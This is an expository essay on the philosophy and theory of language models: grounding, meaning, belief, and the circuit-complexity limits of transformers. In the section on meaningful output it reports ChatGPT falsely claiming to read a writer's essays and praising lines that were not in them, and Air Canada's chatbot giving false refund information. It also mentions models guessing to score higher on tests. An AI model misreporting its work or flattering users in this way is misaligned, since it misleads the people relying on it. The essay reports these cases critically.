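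Researchers can test this claim. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which Julie Kallini and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on English and on artificially distorted versions of it. The models learned less well as the languages became more impossible. However, some of the distortions shuffled the words at random, which destroys information and would make prediction harder for any learner.

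Wang and Ma ran a smaller experiment with two other distortions. They reversed every sentence in one version of English, and in the other they inserted a negation at a position that depended on whether the number of words was odd or even. GPT-2 learned ordinary English best, and its final prediction error on reversed English was up to 2.25 times as high. Reversal loses no information, so a perfect predictor would do equally well on both, and the gap must come from how GPT-2 learns. An older type of network, the LSTM, showed little difference between the languages, so Chomsky's claim may be closer to the truth for some networks than for others.

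But reversed English keeps the grouping of words into phrases, just in mirror image, so it isn't a very good example of what Chomsky means by an impossible language. The counting rule is a much better example, and the results for it were mixed. GPT-2 did clearly worse with it than with English on a small set of simple sentences, but almost as well on a larger and more natural collection. Wang and Ma trained only one model for each condition, so chance may explain some of the differences. The experiments are evidence against the claim that these models have no preference at all for natural languages, but they don't show that the models have the same preference as humans.

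Even if Chomsky were completely right, he would have shown only that LLMs don't learn language the way humans do. That would make them poor models of a child but not unintelligent, since being able to learn more kinds of system than humans can isn't usually a sign of low intelligence.

### Are these states beliefs?

When the Othello researchers changed the network's internal board, they gave it something that resembles a false belief. Its activity represented a white disc as black, and it chose moves that would have been legal if the disc had been black. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether states like this meet the conditions that philosophers have proposed for mental representation. They consider five, and argue that LLMs satisfy all of them:

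| Condition | Evidence of the relevant kind |
|---|---|
| The state carries information about the world | Probes can read the Othello board from a network's activity |
| It helps to cause behaviour | Changing the internal board changes the moves |
| It takes part in recognisable reasoning | Features for Texas lead from Dallas to Austin |
| Its structure mirrors what it represents | Similar colours have similar internal representations |
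| A process of selection produced it | Training keeps changes that improve the model's predictions |

The evidence for the third condition is the most uneven, because the taxi networks' directions would not fit together into any real map. Some philosophers would add a sixth condition, about meaning: the state must be connected to the thing itself and not just to words for it.

Believing something takes more than representing it. A person who believes that a bridge is closed acts on that information by taking another road. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask whether LLMs have stable dispositions to act that are best explained by attributing goals to them. They find the behaviour of models in strategic games suggestive but not decisive. If a chatbot defends a claim in one conversation and rejects it in the next because someone phrased the question differently, it is hard to say that it believes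 either the claim or its negation.

Grzankowski and colleagues propose a less demanding notion of belief, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. To believe something in this sense is to have an internal state that represents it as true and plays the usual causal role of a belief. Human beliefs often involve more, such as the discomfort people tend to feel when they meet evidence against what they believe, but we can reasonably doubt that this discomfort is part of what makes something a belief. One might object that choosing a definition LLMs can meet makes it trivial that they have beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that the definition describes a real kind of mental state, which people have too, even if theirs is usually richer.

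This description seems right for the clearest cases, such as the internal state that represents Texas when a model reasons from Dallas to Austin. It is harder to say what an agent believes when it works on a program for a day. Much of what guides it is in notes and plans that it writes and later rereads, and its internal states last only as long as the computation that uses them. People also rely on notebooks, but someone who loses a notebook still has most of her beliefs.

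## Can a system learn what words mean, and learn to think, from text?

### The dictionary and the octopus

A language model can use its features for Texas to link Dallas to Austin, but it has never been to Texas. Many philosophers think a symbol means something to the system that uses it only if the symbol is connected in some way to the thing it stands for. They call this connection grounding.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a machine could have a meaning for the machine itself and not just for the people who read them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every entry leads to more symbols that the learner can't read. If she already speaks another language, she might eventually work out the meanings, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, because she knows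 what people tend to write about. Harnad thought this would be impossible for someone with no first language, and that a program that only manipulates symbols was in the same position.

His solution was to start from the senses. A system would first record the patterns that horses and other objects produce on its sensors. It would then learn which features distinguish horses from everything else, and attach the name "horse" to those features. After that it could learn some words from descriptions. If it can recognise horses and stripes, "a horse with stripes" is enough to teach it "zebra". Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn the features, and he didn't count such networks as symbol systems. As Mollo and Millière note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad was criticising only symbolic AI, while Searle's Chinese room was meant to cover neural networks too. But a network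 trained only on text has no sensors, so it too seems able to relate words only to other words.

Bender and Koller (2020) made this case against language models with a story in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is extremely good at finding patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

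Bender and Koller expect the octopus to manage small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how well it works. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't try the design. It might reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that in similar exchanges. A might be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would fail at this point.

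The argument depends on how they define meaning. They call the observable part of language, such as sounds or marks, its form. They define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i), in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate, usually about the world outside language. To understand e is to work out i. Text contains only the expressions, and their premise is that nobody could work out what the expressions are used to communicate from the expressions alone, however many they had.

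When Bender and Koller typed a version of the bear emergency into GPT-2, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the story was a poor prediction of what language models would be able to do. This doesn't refute the premise, because today's models learn from more than text. But Bender and Koller had also argued that an octopus without meaning could keep up only by memorising infinitely many replies, since people always have new things to say. They overlooked the possibility that it could learn general procedures, as the Othello network did.

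Bender and Koller also proposed a cleaner test. Suppose we train a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, but never show it what any program does, and then ask it to run one. They considered this plainly unfair, and used it to argue that a model can't learn what code means from the code alone. Colleagues objected that code on GitHub includes tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, and Bender and Koller agreed that a model might learn what Java means from these, if its developers equipped it to recognise them. This is easy to concede for Java because a program's output can itself be text. English text contains questions with their answers, and plans with reports of how they turned out, but it doesn't contain the physical things it describes, such as bears.

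Bender and Koller also cite evidence from how children learn language. Dutch children who liked watching German television didn't learn German from it, and toddlers have larger vocabularies if their parents often name whatever the child is already looking at. This is good evidence about how children learn words, but much weaker evidence about a learner that can go through more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes.

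### The structure of the world in text

People write that Austin is the capital of Texas because it is, so the relations among words in a large body of text resemble relations among things in the world. A model that learns how the words are related therefore learns a good deal about how the things are related. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, go further and say that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts. We know what "perpetual motion machine" means, even though nobody can point to one, because we know how it relates to energy, motion and machines.

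But a structure doesn't determine what it is the structure of. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) imagine a community that uses the same sentences as English speakers but means wildly different things by them. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours. A less extreme example is a mirror image of our world, where people would write the same books as we do but use "left" for what we call right. A model that had only the books couldn't distinguish which world they described.

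Few pairs of words can be swapped as neatly as "left" and "right", and the model could give good directions in either world, because its readers would know which way to turn. The text doesn't link the structure as a whole to the world, and this link may matter a great deal for meaning but make little difference to reasoning.

Millière and Buckner mention another problem for Piantadosi and Hill. Ned Block, who developed the theory Piantadosi and Hill draw on, counted a concept's connections to perception and action as part of its role, and a model trained only on text has neither kind of connection in any straightforward sense. The theory in its original form therefore supports only the claim that LLMs have part of what meaning requires.

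### Borrowed names

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give a different reply. They draw on semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as the word's history. Suppose that Luke first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a one-sentence article, which wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only belief about Peano is true of Gödel. His word refers to Peano because he picked it up from people whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself.

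If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't refer to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model is more like Luke or more like the ants. A model trained on the article Luke read got the name from the same source he did. People had been using the shapes in its input to refer to Peano, so the input was more than a string of shapes. A word can keep its reference even if whoever uses it knows nothing about its history.

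But Luke also belongs to a community of speakers, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model does. The philosopher Saul Kripke thought that people who pick up a name must intend to use it as others do. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to my pet aardvark, I'm no longer talking about the emperor. Millière and Buckner describe several attempts to do without this intention. According to one, developers build models to continue existing patterns of use, and this design keeps a name's reference stable as a person's intention does. This works less well when models invent names for things they have just made, such as the parts of a picture drawn with keyboard characters, because there is no earlier use to continue.

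Externalism also makes it very easy to refer to things. Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and a model might do so too. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner add that an inherited link to the world may not be enough for grounding if nothing in the system has the function of tracking the world. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a chatbot's false sentence about Peano is still about Peano, but we have yet to find out how much the chatbot understands.

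### Pictures, sounds and test results

Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained on form alone, and they accept that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs or records of interaction. Developers now train leading models on images and sound as well as text, and reward them for writing programs that work, so these models are, in effect, no longer trained on form alone.

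It is less clear how much this helps. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) discuss an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a matching scene made a word easier for a model to predict than word patterns alone could explain. When the researchers disabled some of the attention components that carried information about the scene, the predictions got worse, so the models were using the scene. Other researchers found that models trained on images still differ from people in how they respond to an object's orientation and to what someone could do with it.

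Floridi and colleagues don't think images could ground a model's words. They argue that a photograph of a coffee cup is a representation people made, so a model that connects it with the word "cup" has only connected one representation with another. They say the same about robots, which process data from their sensors. But human brains receive only nerve signals, and we don't usually conclude that people have no contact with cups. Floridi and colleagues answer that people experience the world, while machines only process representations. This turns grounding into a question about consciousness, but a system that isn't conscious could still reliably connect the word "cup" with cups.

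Millière and Buckner report a view on which meaning depends on whether training has selected some of a model's internal states because they keep track of the world. On this view, the model does not need images or a body, and having them would not be enough. Training on text could select such states if people reward the model for accurate answers and the training strengthens the states that produced them. It is hard to know how often this happens, because people also reward answers that merely sound accurate.

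The results of an agent's actions make a better case for grounding than photographs do. When an agent runs a program it has just written and gets an error message, the program caused that message. Floridi and colleagues count tool outputs as more content for the model to consult, but no one had written a description of this particular failure that the model could copy. So at least some of the agent's words about programs and files are connected to the things they describe by more than other people's writing. The argument doesn't extend to words for things the agent doesn't act on, such as coconuts.

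### Meaning and intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a connection to the world is not enough. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that LLMs can't have these intentions. It follows that nothing an LLM writes has any meaning.

To show that meaning requires intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman called Sita who sees something stuck in a window. She thinks it is the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else can see this, so they assume that is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge that what she said was false. If we do, then her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to take it the other way. The same point applies, they argue, to pronouns,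 to words such as "tall", and finally to all words, because marks and sounds have no meaning of their own and a speaker has to be following the conventions of a particular language.

Speakers don't have to be aware of any of this. Sita intends to talk about the animal simply because her thought about it explains why she said "bat". So whether an LLM has intentions depends on what causes its output, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think the causes are the wrong kind. The software that splits text into tokens gives "bat" the same number, and so the same vector, whichever sort of bat it refers to. Training teaches the model only which tokens tend to follow which. The program also selects each token partly at random.

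The point about vectors is true only at the start of the computation, because attention soon gives "bat" different vectors in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. The point about training repeats the redescription fallacy. Randomness affects which token the program picks, but something in the model still has to make some tokens much more likely than others. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, and the experiment that replaced Texas features with California ones found such a connection. They could reply that the features don't represent Texas because nothing grounds them, but then the argument from intentions depends on the argument from grounding and adds little to it.

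Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, deny that a system needs intentions for its output to be meaningful. They separate what a sentence means from what the system means by it. If Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary English meaning and is true, whether or not Claude means anything by it. They call meaning "a low bar" and point out that people's words can also mean something other than what the speaker had in mind.

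Stone and Stojnić argue that we can fault a language model's answers for being false only if those answers mean something. In 2025, for example, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her that it was reading every word, and it praised lines that were not in her essays.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the answers have "ersatz" meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. If so, the pretence can have legal consequences. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a passenger false information about refunds for bereaved travellers. A simpler account is that the chatbot's sentences had their ordinary meaning and the airline was responsible for them.

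We learn little about intelligence from either side's conclusion. A system could meet Stone and Stojnić's low standard without being intelligent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that text they consider meaningless can still give people knowledge, so an LLM could be very good at its work even if they are right.

### Getting round the problem

Floridi and colleagues offer an explanation of how a model without grounding can be so useful. The people who wrote that snow is white had seen and touched snow, and other people could ask them to justify what they said. The model finds patterns in their sentences and produces new ones, which a human reader connects to snow again. In their view, the model circumvents the grounding problem without solving it, because all the grounding comes from the people who wrote the original text and the people who read the output.

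They express this formally. Let h be the situation of a person with a question. P_human(h) is the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources in that situation, and P_AI(h) is the set of claims that a reader would take from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that every claim in the answer also belongs to the human set. Any claim outside that set is a hallucination. Floridi and colleagues think that hallucinations can't be eliminated, because the model has no access of its own to snow and so can't check whether a likely sentence is true.

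The definition is hard to apply to discoveries. When Claude built an operator with no invariant subspace, no source contained that result. If the ideally informed person can deduce everything that follows from the sources, the result was in the human set all along, although no actual person had been able to find it. If she can't, a correct proof was a hallucination by this definition. Either way, Claude was not confined to claims that people had already made. Mathematics may be a special case, since checking a proof doesn't require observing physical things like snow.

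The account seems right about where a text-trained model's knowledge of snow comes from. Most of us know about Antarctica in a similar way, though we have seen ice elsewhere. But borrowed grounding limits a model's intelligence only if the model can't do something that people with direct experience can, and the account gives us little reason to expect this except on questions that require new observations of the world. An agent with instruments could make those observations, even if Floridi and colleagues would not call that grounding.

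Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that meaning remains on the human side, however capable the models become. On this view, taking part in a language involves making commitments that others can challenge and bearing the consequences if they prove unjustified. Air Canada could do this, but its chatbot could not. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put an artificial system in that position. Fenoglio also accepts that no behaviour could count as evidence against the view, because it concerns a model's standing among people, not its abilities. For the same reason, the view can't be used to predict that a model will fail at any task.

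### Is language the same as thought?

Even if a model can learn what words mean, it might not be able to learn to think, because thinking may be different from using language. In 2024 Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed the evidence for this difference in *Nature*. Brain imaging shows that people use largely different regions for language and for tasks such as mathematics. People with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can often still solve mathematical problems, follow nonverbal instructions and understand how other people feel, so these abilities can't depend on having language at the time.

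Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, applied this research to AI in an essay for The Verge in November 2025. Landymore's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says* quotes Riley's conclusion that LLMs "emulate the communicative function of language" and not the separate process of thinking and reasoning, however many data centres companies build. Riley argues that if human thought is largely independent of language, we have little reason to expect better and better models of language to become intelligent.

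The brain research shows that people can think without language, but Riley's argument depends on a different claim, that a system can't learn to think from language. The first doesn't imply the second. Geometry doesn't require sight, since blind people can do it, but most sighted people learn it by looking at diagrams.

Riley's argument also relies on two meanings of "language". In the brain research, language is the ability to produce and understand words and sentences. The language in an LLM's training data is everything people have written down, including proofs, chess games, medical cases and computer programs. People used their whole brains to produce these texts, not just the regions that handle language. A network that learned only what those regions do would be good at grammar but bad at predicting the next line of a proof, so training pushes it to learn more. Piantadosi evidently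 sees no conflict, since he co-wrote both the *Nature* review and the defence of the idea that LLMs can learn meanings from text.

Riley adds that AI can only remix what people already know and will be "forever trapped in the vocabulary we've encoded". Landymore reports a related argument by David Cropley, an engineering professor, who calculates that LLMs can never be more creative than an average person. He argues that because LLMs work with probabilities, they reach a point where anything more original would be nonsense. But a text made of probable words can still be improbable as a whole. If each of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole text has a probability of 0.9^1,000, or about 1 in 10^46. The proofs that models found in 2026 were new, though they mostly use vocabulary that mathematicians already had, as most human proofs do.

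The research on the brain does give us a good reason not to be too impressed by fluent prose. If language and thought can be separate in people, they can presumably be separate in machines, so a well-written essay is weaker evidence of thought than a working program or a valid proof. People are used to treating a varied conversation as evidence of thought because, until recently, almost nothing except a person could hold one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls seeing a mind behind any coherent text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

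We have to study a network to find out whether it has learned to reason. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment with a transformer trained on simple programs in which one variable takes its value from another. Given a = 5, b = a and c = b, for example, it had to find the value of c. Early in training it relied on shortcuts tied to particular content, but it later developed a general method for following the chain of variables. That network didn't have to handle ordinary text. There is evidence that LLMs have a general procedure for judging syllogisms, and that other parts of the network can override it when a valid argument's conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. People's judgements are biased in a similar way, and we don't conclude from this that they can't reason.

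## Do theorems about transformers and formal systems limit what language models can think?

A transformer can learn a general method for following a chain of variables, but it has only a fixed number of layers in which to apply that method. Computer scientists have proved theorems about what such a network can compute, and older theorems by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing cover formal systems and computer programs in general. A theorem is better evidence of a limit in principle than any number of failed tests, but it applies only when its exact conditions are met.

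### A fixed number of steps per token

A transformer processes all the tokens of its input at the same time within each layer. But each layer needs the results of the one before it, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can take before it produces a token. The open model Qwen-2.5-32B has 64 layers whether its input is ten tokens long or ten thousand, so a longer input adds parallel calculations but no sequential steps.

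This parallel design suits modern chips and makes it practical to train on trillions of words. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, suggest that it also limits what the network can compute, and that any equally parallel network would have similar limits. They measured these limits with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each take in some bits and give out one. An AND gate gives 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate gives 1 if more than half of them are. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

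A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem whose inputs vary in length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. The class TC0 (for "threshold circuit") contains the problems that such a family can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, if the depth is the same for every n and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Merrill and Sabharwal also require that a simple procedure can generate all the circuits.

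They proved that everything a transformer can compute in a single pass is in TC0. Attention mostly consists of weighted averages, and circuits of this kind can add up n numbers and divide the total without getting deeper as n grows. They can imitate the small network that follows attention in each layer just as easily. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the last step as stitching together the circuits for the different layers. Since the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the whole circuit. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the model have about log n bits, which is about 20 for a text of a million tokens. That is enough to record a position in the text but not to pack the whole text into one number.

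TC0 includes nontrivial problems, such as multiplying and dividing long numbers. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists multi-digit addition among the things a fixed-depth transformer can't compute, but this doesn't follow from the bound, because addition is also in TC0. If a model gets long sums wrong, the reason must be something other than the bound, such as its training.

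### Five cups

Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone reads out a long list of swaps. We want to know where each cup ends up. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use a list that begins like this:

| Swap | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
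| Positions 4 and 2 | C D E B A |

There are only 120 possible arrangements, and a child could keep track with pen and paper. If a transformer has to answer immediately, it receives the whole list at once and has a fixed number of layers to process it. It can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But the number of rounds keeps growing with the length of the list, so for a long enough list this method needs more rounds than the layers can carry out.

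Some problems of this type have shortcuts. With only two cups, we need to know only whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which a majority circuit can work out by counting. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) found shortcuts of fixed depth for such problems when their rearrangements break down into simpler parts that behave like counting. The rearrangements of up to four objects break down this way, but those of five don't.

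However, no one has proved that TC0 circuits can't solve the problem with five cups. It is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class whose circuits may grow in depth with log n, so if TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1. Most complexity theorists believe they can't, but as Merrill and colleagues point out, nobody has proved that even one problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time is outside TC0.

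We can prove more if we assume, realistically, that the model stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that such a transformer falls into a smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates. Circuits in AC0 provably can't tell whether a long enough input contains an odd or even number of 1s, so the transformer can't keep track of even two cups through enough swaps.

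"Eventually" can mean only for very long inputs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to solve problems like the five cups for inputs of length n, where the brackets mean rounding up. If each swap takes one token, 64 layers are enough for 16,384 swaps, and 125 layers for more than a billion. The right weights exist for each of these lengths, though training might not find them. Chen, Peng and Wu proved a limit on a related task without relying on any unproved conjecture. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated that their theorem would apply to a model with 28 layers only if the prompt's length were a number with about 10^34 digits.

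*Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) gives the theory little support, even though leading models failed its test. The models watched 12-second videos in which three identical cups or cards changed places five times. They did no better than guessing, and their accuracy fell sharply after a single swap. But tracking three objects through five swaps is well within what the theorems allow. The stronger models failed because they misperceived the videos: they wrote out sensible reasoning about swaps that they had seen incorrectly or that never happened. When Liu and Lee trained a model to write down the target's position every half second before answering, it was right 91% of the time.

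### What writing things down adds

If the model writes down the arrangement of the cups after every swap, it gets a new pass through its layers for each line, and each line depends only on the previous one and the next swap. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), one or two layers are then enough for any number of cups.

Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on sequences of rearrangements of five objects. Models that had to answer at once were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing. Another group of models also failed, even though they received the correct intermediate arrangements during training, because they couldn't write them down and read them back. This suggests that the written steps helped by allowing more computation, not just by providing more information to learn from.

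How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. The table combines results from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey and Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Hardly anything more |
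| About n | Anything that needs a fixed amount of memory and one reading of the input, including the five cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Everything that a Turing machine can compute |

A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite set of internal states. The transformer imitates it by writing one token for each step, which records the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. The transformer has no tape, so it has to compute which symbol the head is now reading. Attention adds up the recorded moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and retrieves the symbol written then.

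These results depend on assumptions about precision and attention. Merrill and Sabharwal allow numbers with about log n bits, where n now includes the tokens the model has written, and they slightly change how the network rescales its numbers between layers. They also use idealised attention that averages over only the best-matching tokens. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every token some weight. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that softmax transformers can also imitate any Turing machine. The construction in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses very low precision and still needs only about t tokens to imitate t steps of the machine, but the number of layers has to grow with log t.

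Real models have limited room to write, just as real computers have limited memory. We still call a laptop a general-purpose computer because it is limited by memory and time, not by the kind of problem. The same is true of a model that can write, especially if it runs as an agent and can save notes in files. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) studies transformers that feed their internal vectors back into themselves without turning them into tokens, which also lets them overcome the limit of fixed depth.

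### What a transformer can express and what training will find

A proof that some setting of the weights solves a problem doesn't show whether training will ever reach that setting. Kurtulush's experiments show how far training can fall short. Three fairly small models were between 54 and 68 percentage points more accurate on two sets of mathematics problems when they could write out their steps, but gained almost nothing on two tests made up mostly of factual questions. The theory would lead us to expect this pattern. But the problems in one of the mathematics sets take only two to eight steps, and the models had 28 to 64 layers, so the theorems can't explain why they did so badly without written steps. Training had apparently not taught them to do these calculations within a single pass.

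The same question arises for long chains of thought, because a model can train only on examples up to a certain length and we want it to stay correct beyond that. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied an idealised learner that picks the simplest transformer of a certain type that fits all its examples. They proved that if its vocabulary is fixed, it can reliably extend its chains of thought to greater lengths only on problems in TC0. On other problems, including the five cups if most theorists are right, it still fails at some greater lengths, however long its training examples are. A chain of thought in theory lets a transformer solve problems beyond TC0, but this learner isn't guaranteed to learn how to do so at every length.

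Kraus and colleagues trace the failure to two operations that transformers don't extend well to longer texts: copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest of several similar entries. They make copying easier with "signposts", unique labels for each position, so that the model can refer to an item by its label. To avoid finding the latest entry, the model records changes instead of values. Suppose a light is off at first, and the record contains "off to on" three times and "on to off" twice. We can tell by counting that the light is now on, without knowing which entry came last. With both methods and an unlimited supply of labels, the idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine at any length.

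The methods also helped real networks. Kraus and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of up to 30 rearrangements of five objects and tested them on sequences of up to 60. With signposts, the models handled sequences about 1.7 times as long as those in training, and recording changes improved the results further. Three larger open models also did better on long sequences when their prompts used ordinary numbers as signposts.

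Other theorists have asked how long training examples must be for a transformer to handle longer inputs correctly. Their main tool is C-RASP, a simple programming language based on counting, whose programs correspond well to the tasks that transformers extend to longer inputs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length for every C-RASP program. As *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) puts it, the required length grows faster than any function a computer could calculate. But these results cover the worst programs in a very broad class. For a narrower class, which corresponds to transformers with fixed precision, a bound exists and grows exponentially with the size of the program. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces this bound to polynomial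 size by measuring the examples in compressed form.

These are good reasons not to assume that a model that handles 100 steps will handle 10,000. They are weaker reasons to think that it can't learn to, since changing how it takes notes can let it handle more steps. An agent can also write a short program to track the cups and run it on a list of any length. Some researchers claim to have proved more generally that learning to behave like a human from data is intractable, but their argument doesn't depend on the depth of transformers.

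### Why some wrong answers are unavoidable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli offered a proof that no language model can avoid making things up. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that goes back to Georg Cantor. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) traces most of the limits on deduction, including those found by Gödel and Turing, to the same method.

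Suppose we can list all the answerers we are interested in, and list the questions. For simplicity, let each answer be yes or no.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerer 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Answerer 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Answerer 3 | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Truth | No | Yes | Yes |

To fill in the last row, we go down the diagonal and reverse each answer in bold. Answerer 1 is then wrong about question 1, answerer 2 about question 2, and so on, however long the list is. If answers can be any text, we can make the true answer to question n differ from what answerers 1 through n would say. Every answerer is then wrong infinitely often. A computer can calculate these "true" answers if it can generate the list and run every answerer on it, so the argument works even for questions that a computer can answer.

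The argument doesn't depend on transformers or on training with text. If a program could compute what a particular person would reply to each question, we could put that program on the list, and the person would be wrong too. The argument also doesn't show which real questions a model will get wrong, because we chose the correct answers to make every program on the list wrong, and the answers to real questions, such as what the capital of France is, aren't chosen that way. Xu and his colleagues also count any reply that differs from the correct one as a hallucination, so a model that admits it doesn't know is hallucinating by their definition.

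Turing's halting problem is a more natural example. No program can correctly answer, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, which Brcic and Yampolskiy describe as a generalisation of this result, covers many other questions about what programs do. A language model that always answered such questions would sometimes be wrong, but it could avoid errors by sometimes declining to answer. Nobody has found a method for people to answer them all either.

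Other theorems are statistical. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that a base model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training data will invent some facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues added in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a finished system could avoid this by saying "I don't know". They blame tests that give no credit for that answer for the fact that models still invent things, because a model that guesses then scores higher on average than one that admits it doesn't know.

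### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The diagonal argument applies to people only if a program could compute what they say. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that no program could, and Roger Penrose developed Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules that a computer could apply to derive theorems. For any such system F that can express basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers, G(F), that is true exactly when F has no proof of it. One can show that if F proved G(F), it would also prove the negation of G(F). So if F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, it can't prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true.

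Applied to a human mathematician, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly the mathematical statements that I can establish.
2. F is consistent, because my mathematical reasoning is.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F doesn't prove G(F), and G(F) is true.
4. I can follow this reasoning, so I can establish G(F).
5. I can therefore establish something that F can't prove, which contradicts the first step.
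6. The same reasoning works for any F, so no formal system, and no computer program, can do all the mathematics that I can.

The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam had made in 1960, is that the fourth step doesn't follow. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G(F) is true, I have to know that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If I am equivalent to F, I can't prove F's consistency either, so the contradiction disappears.

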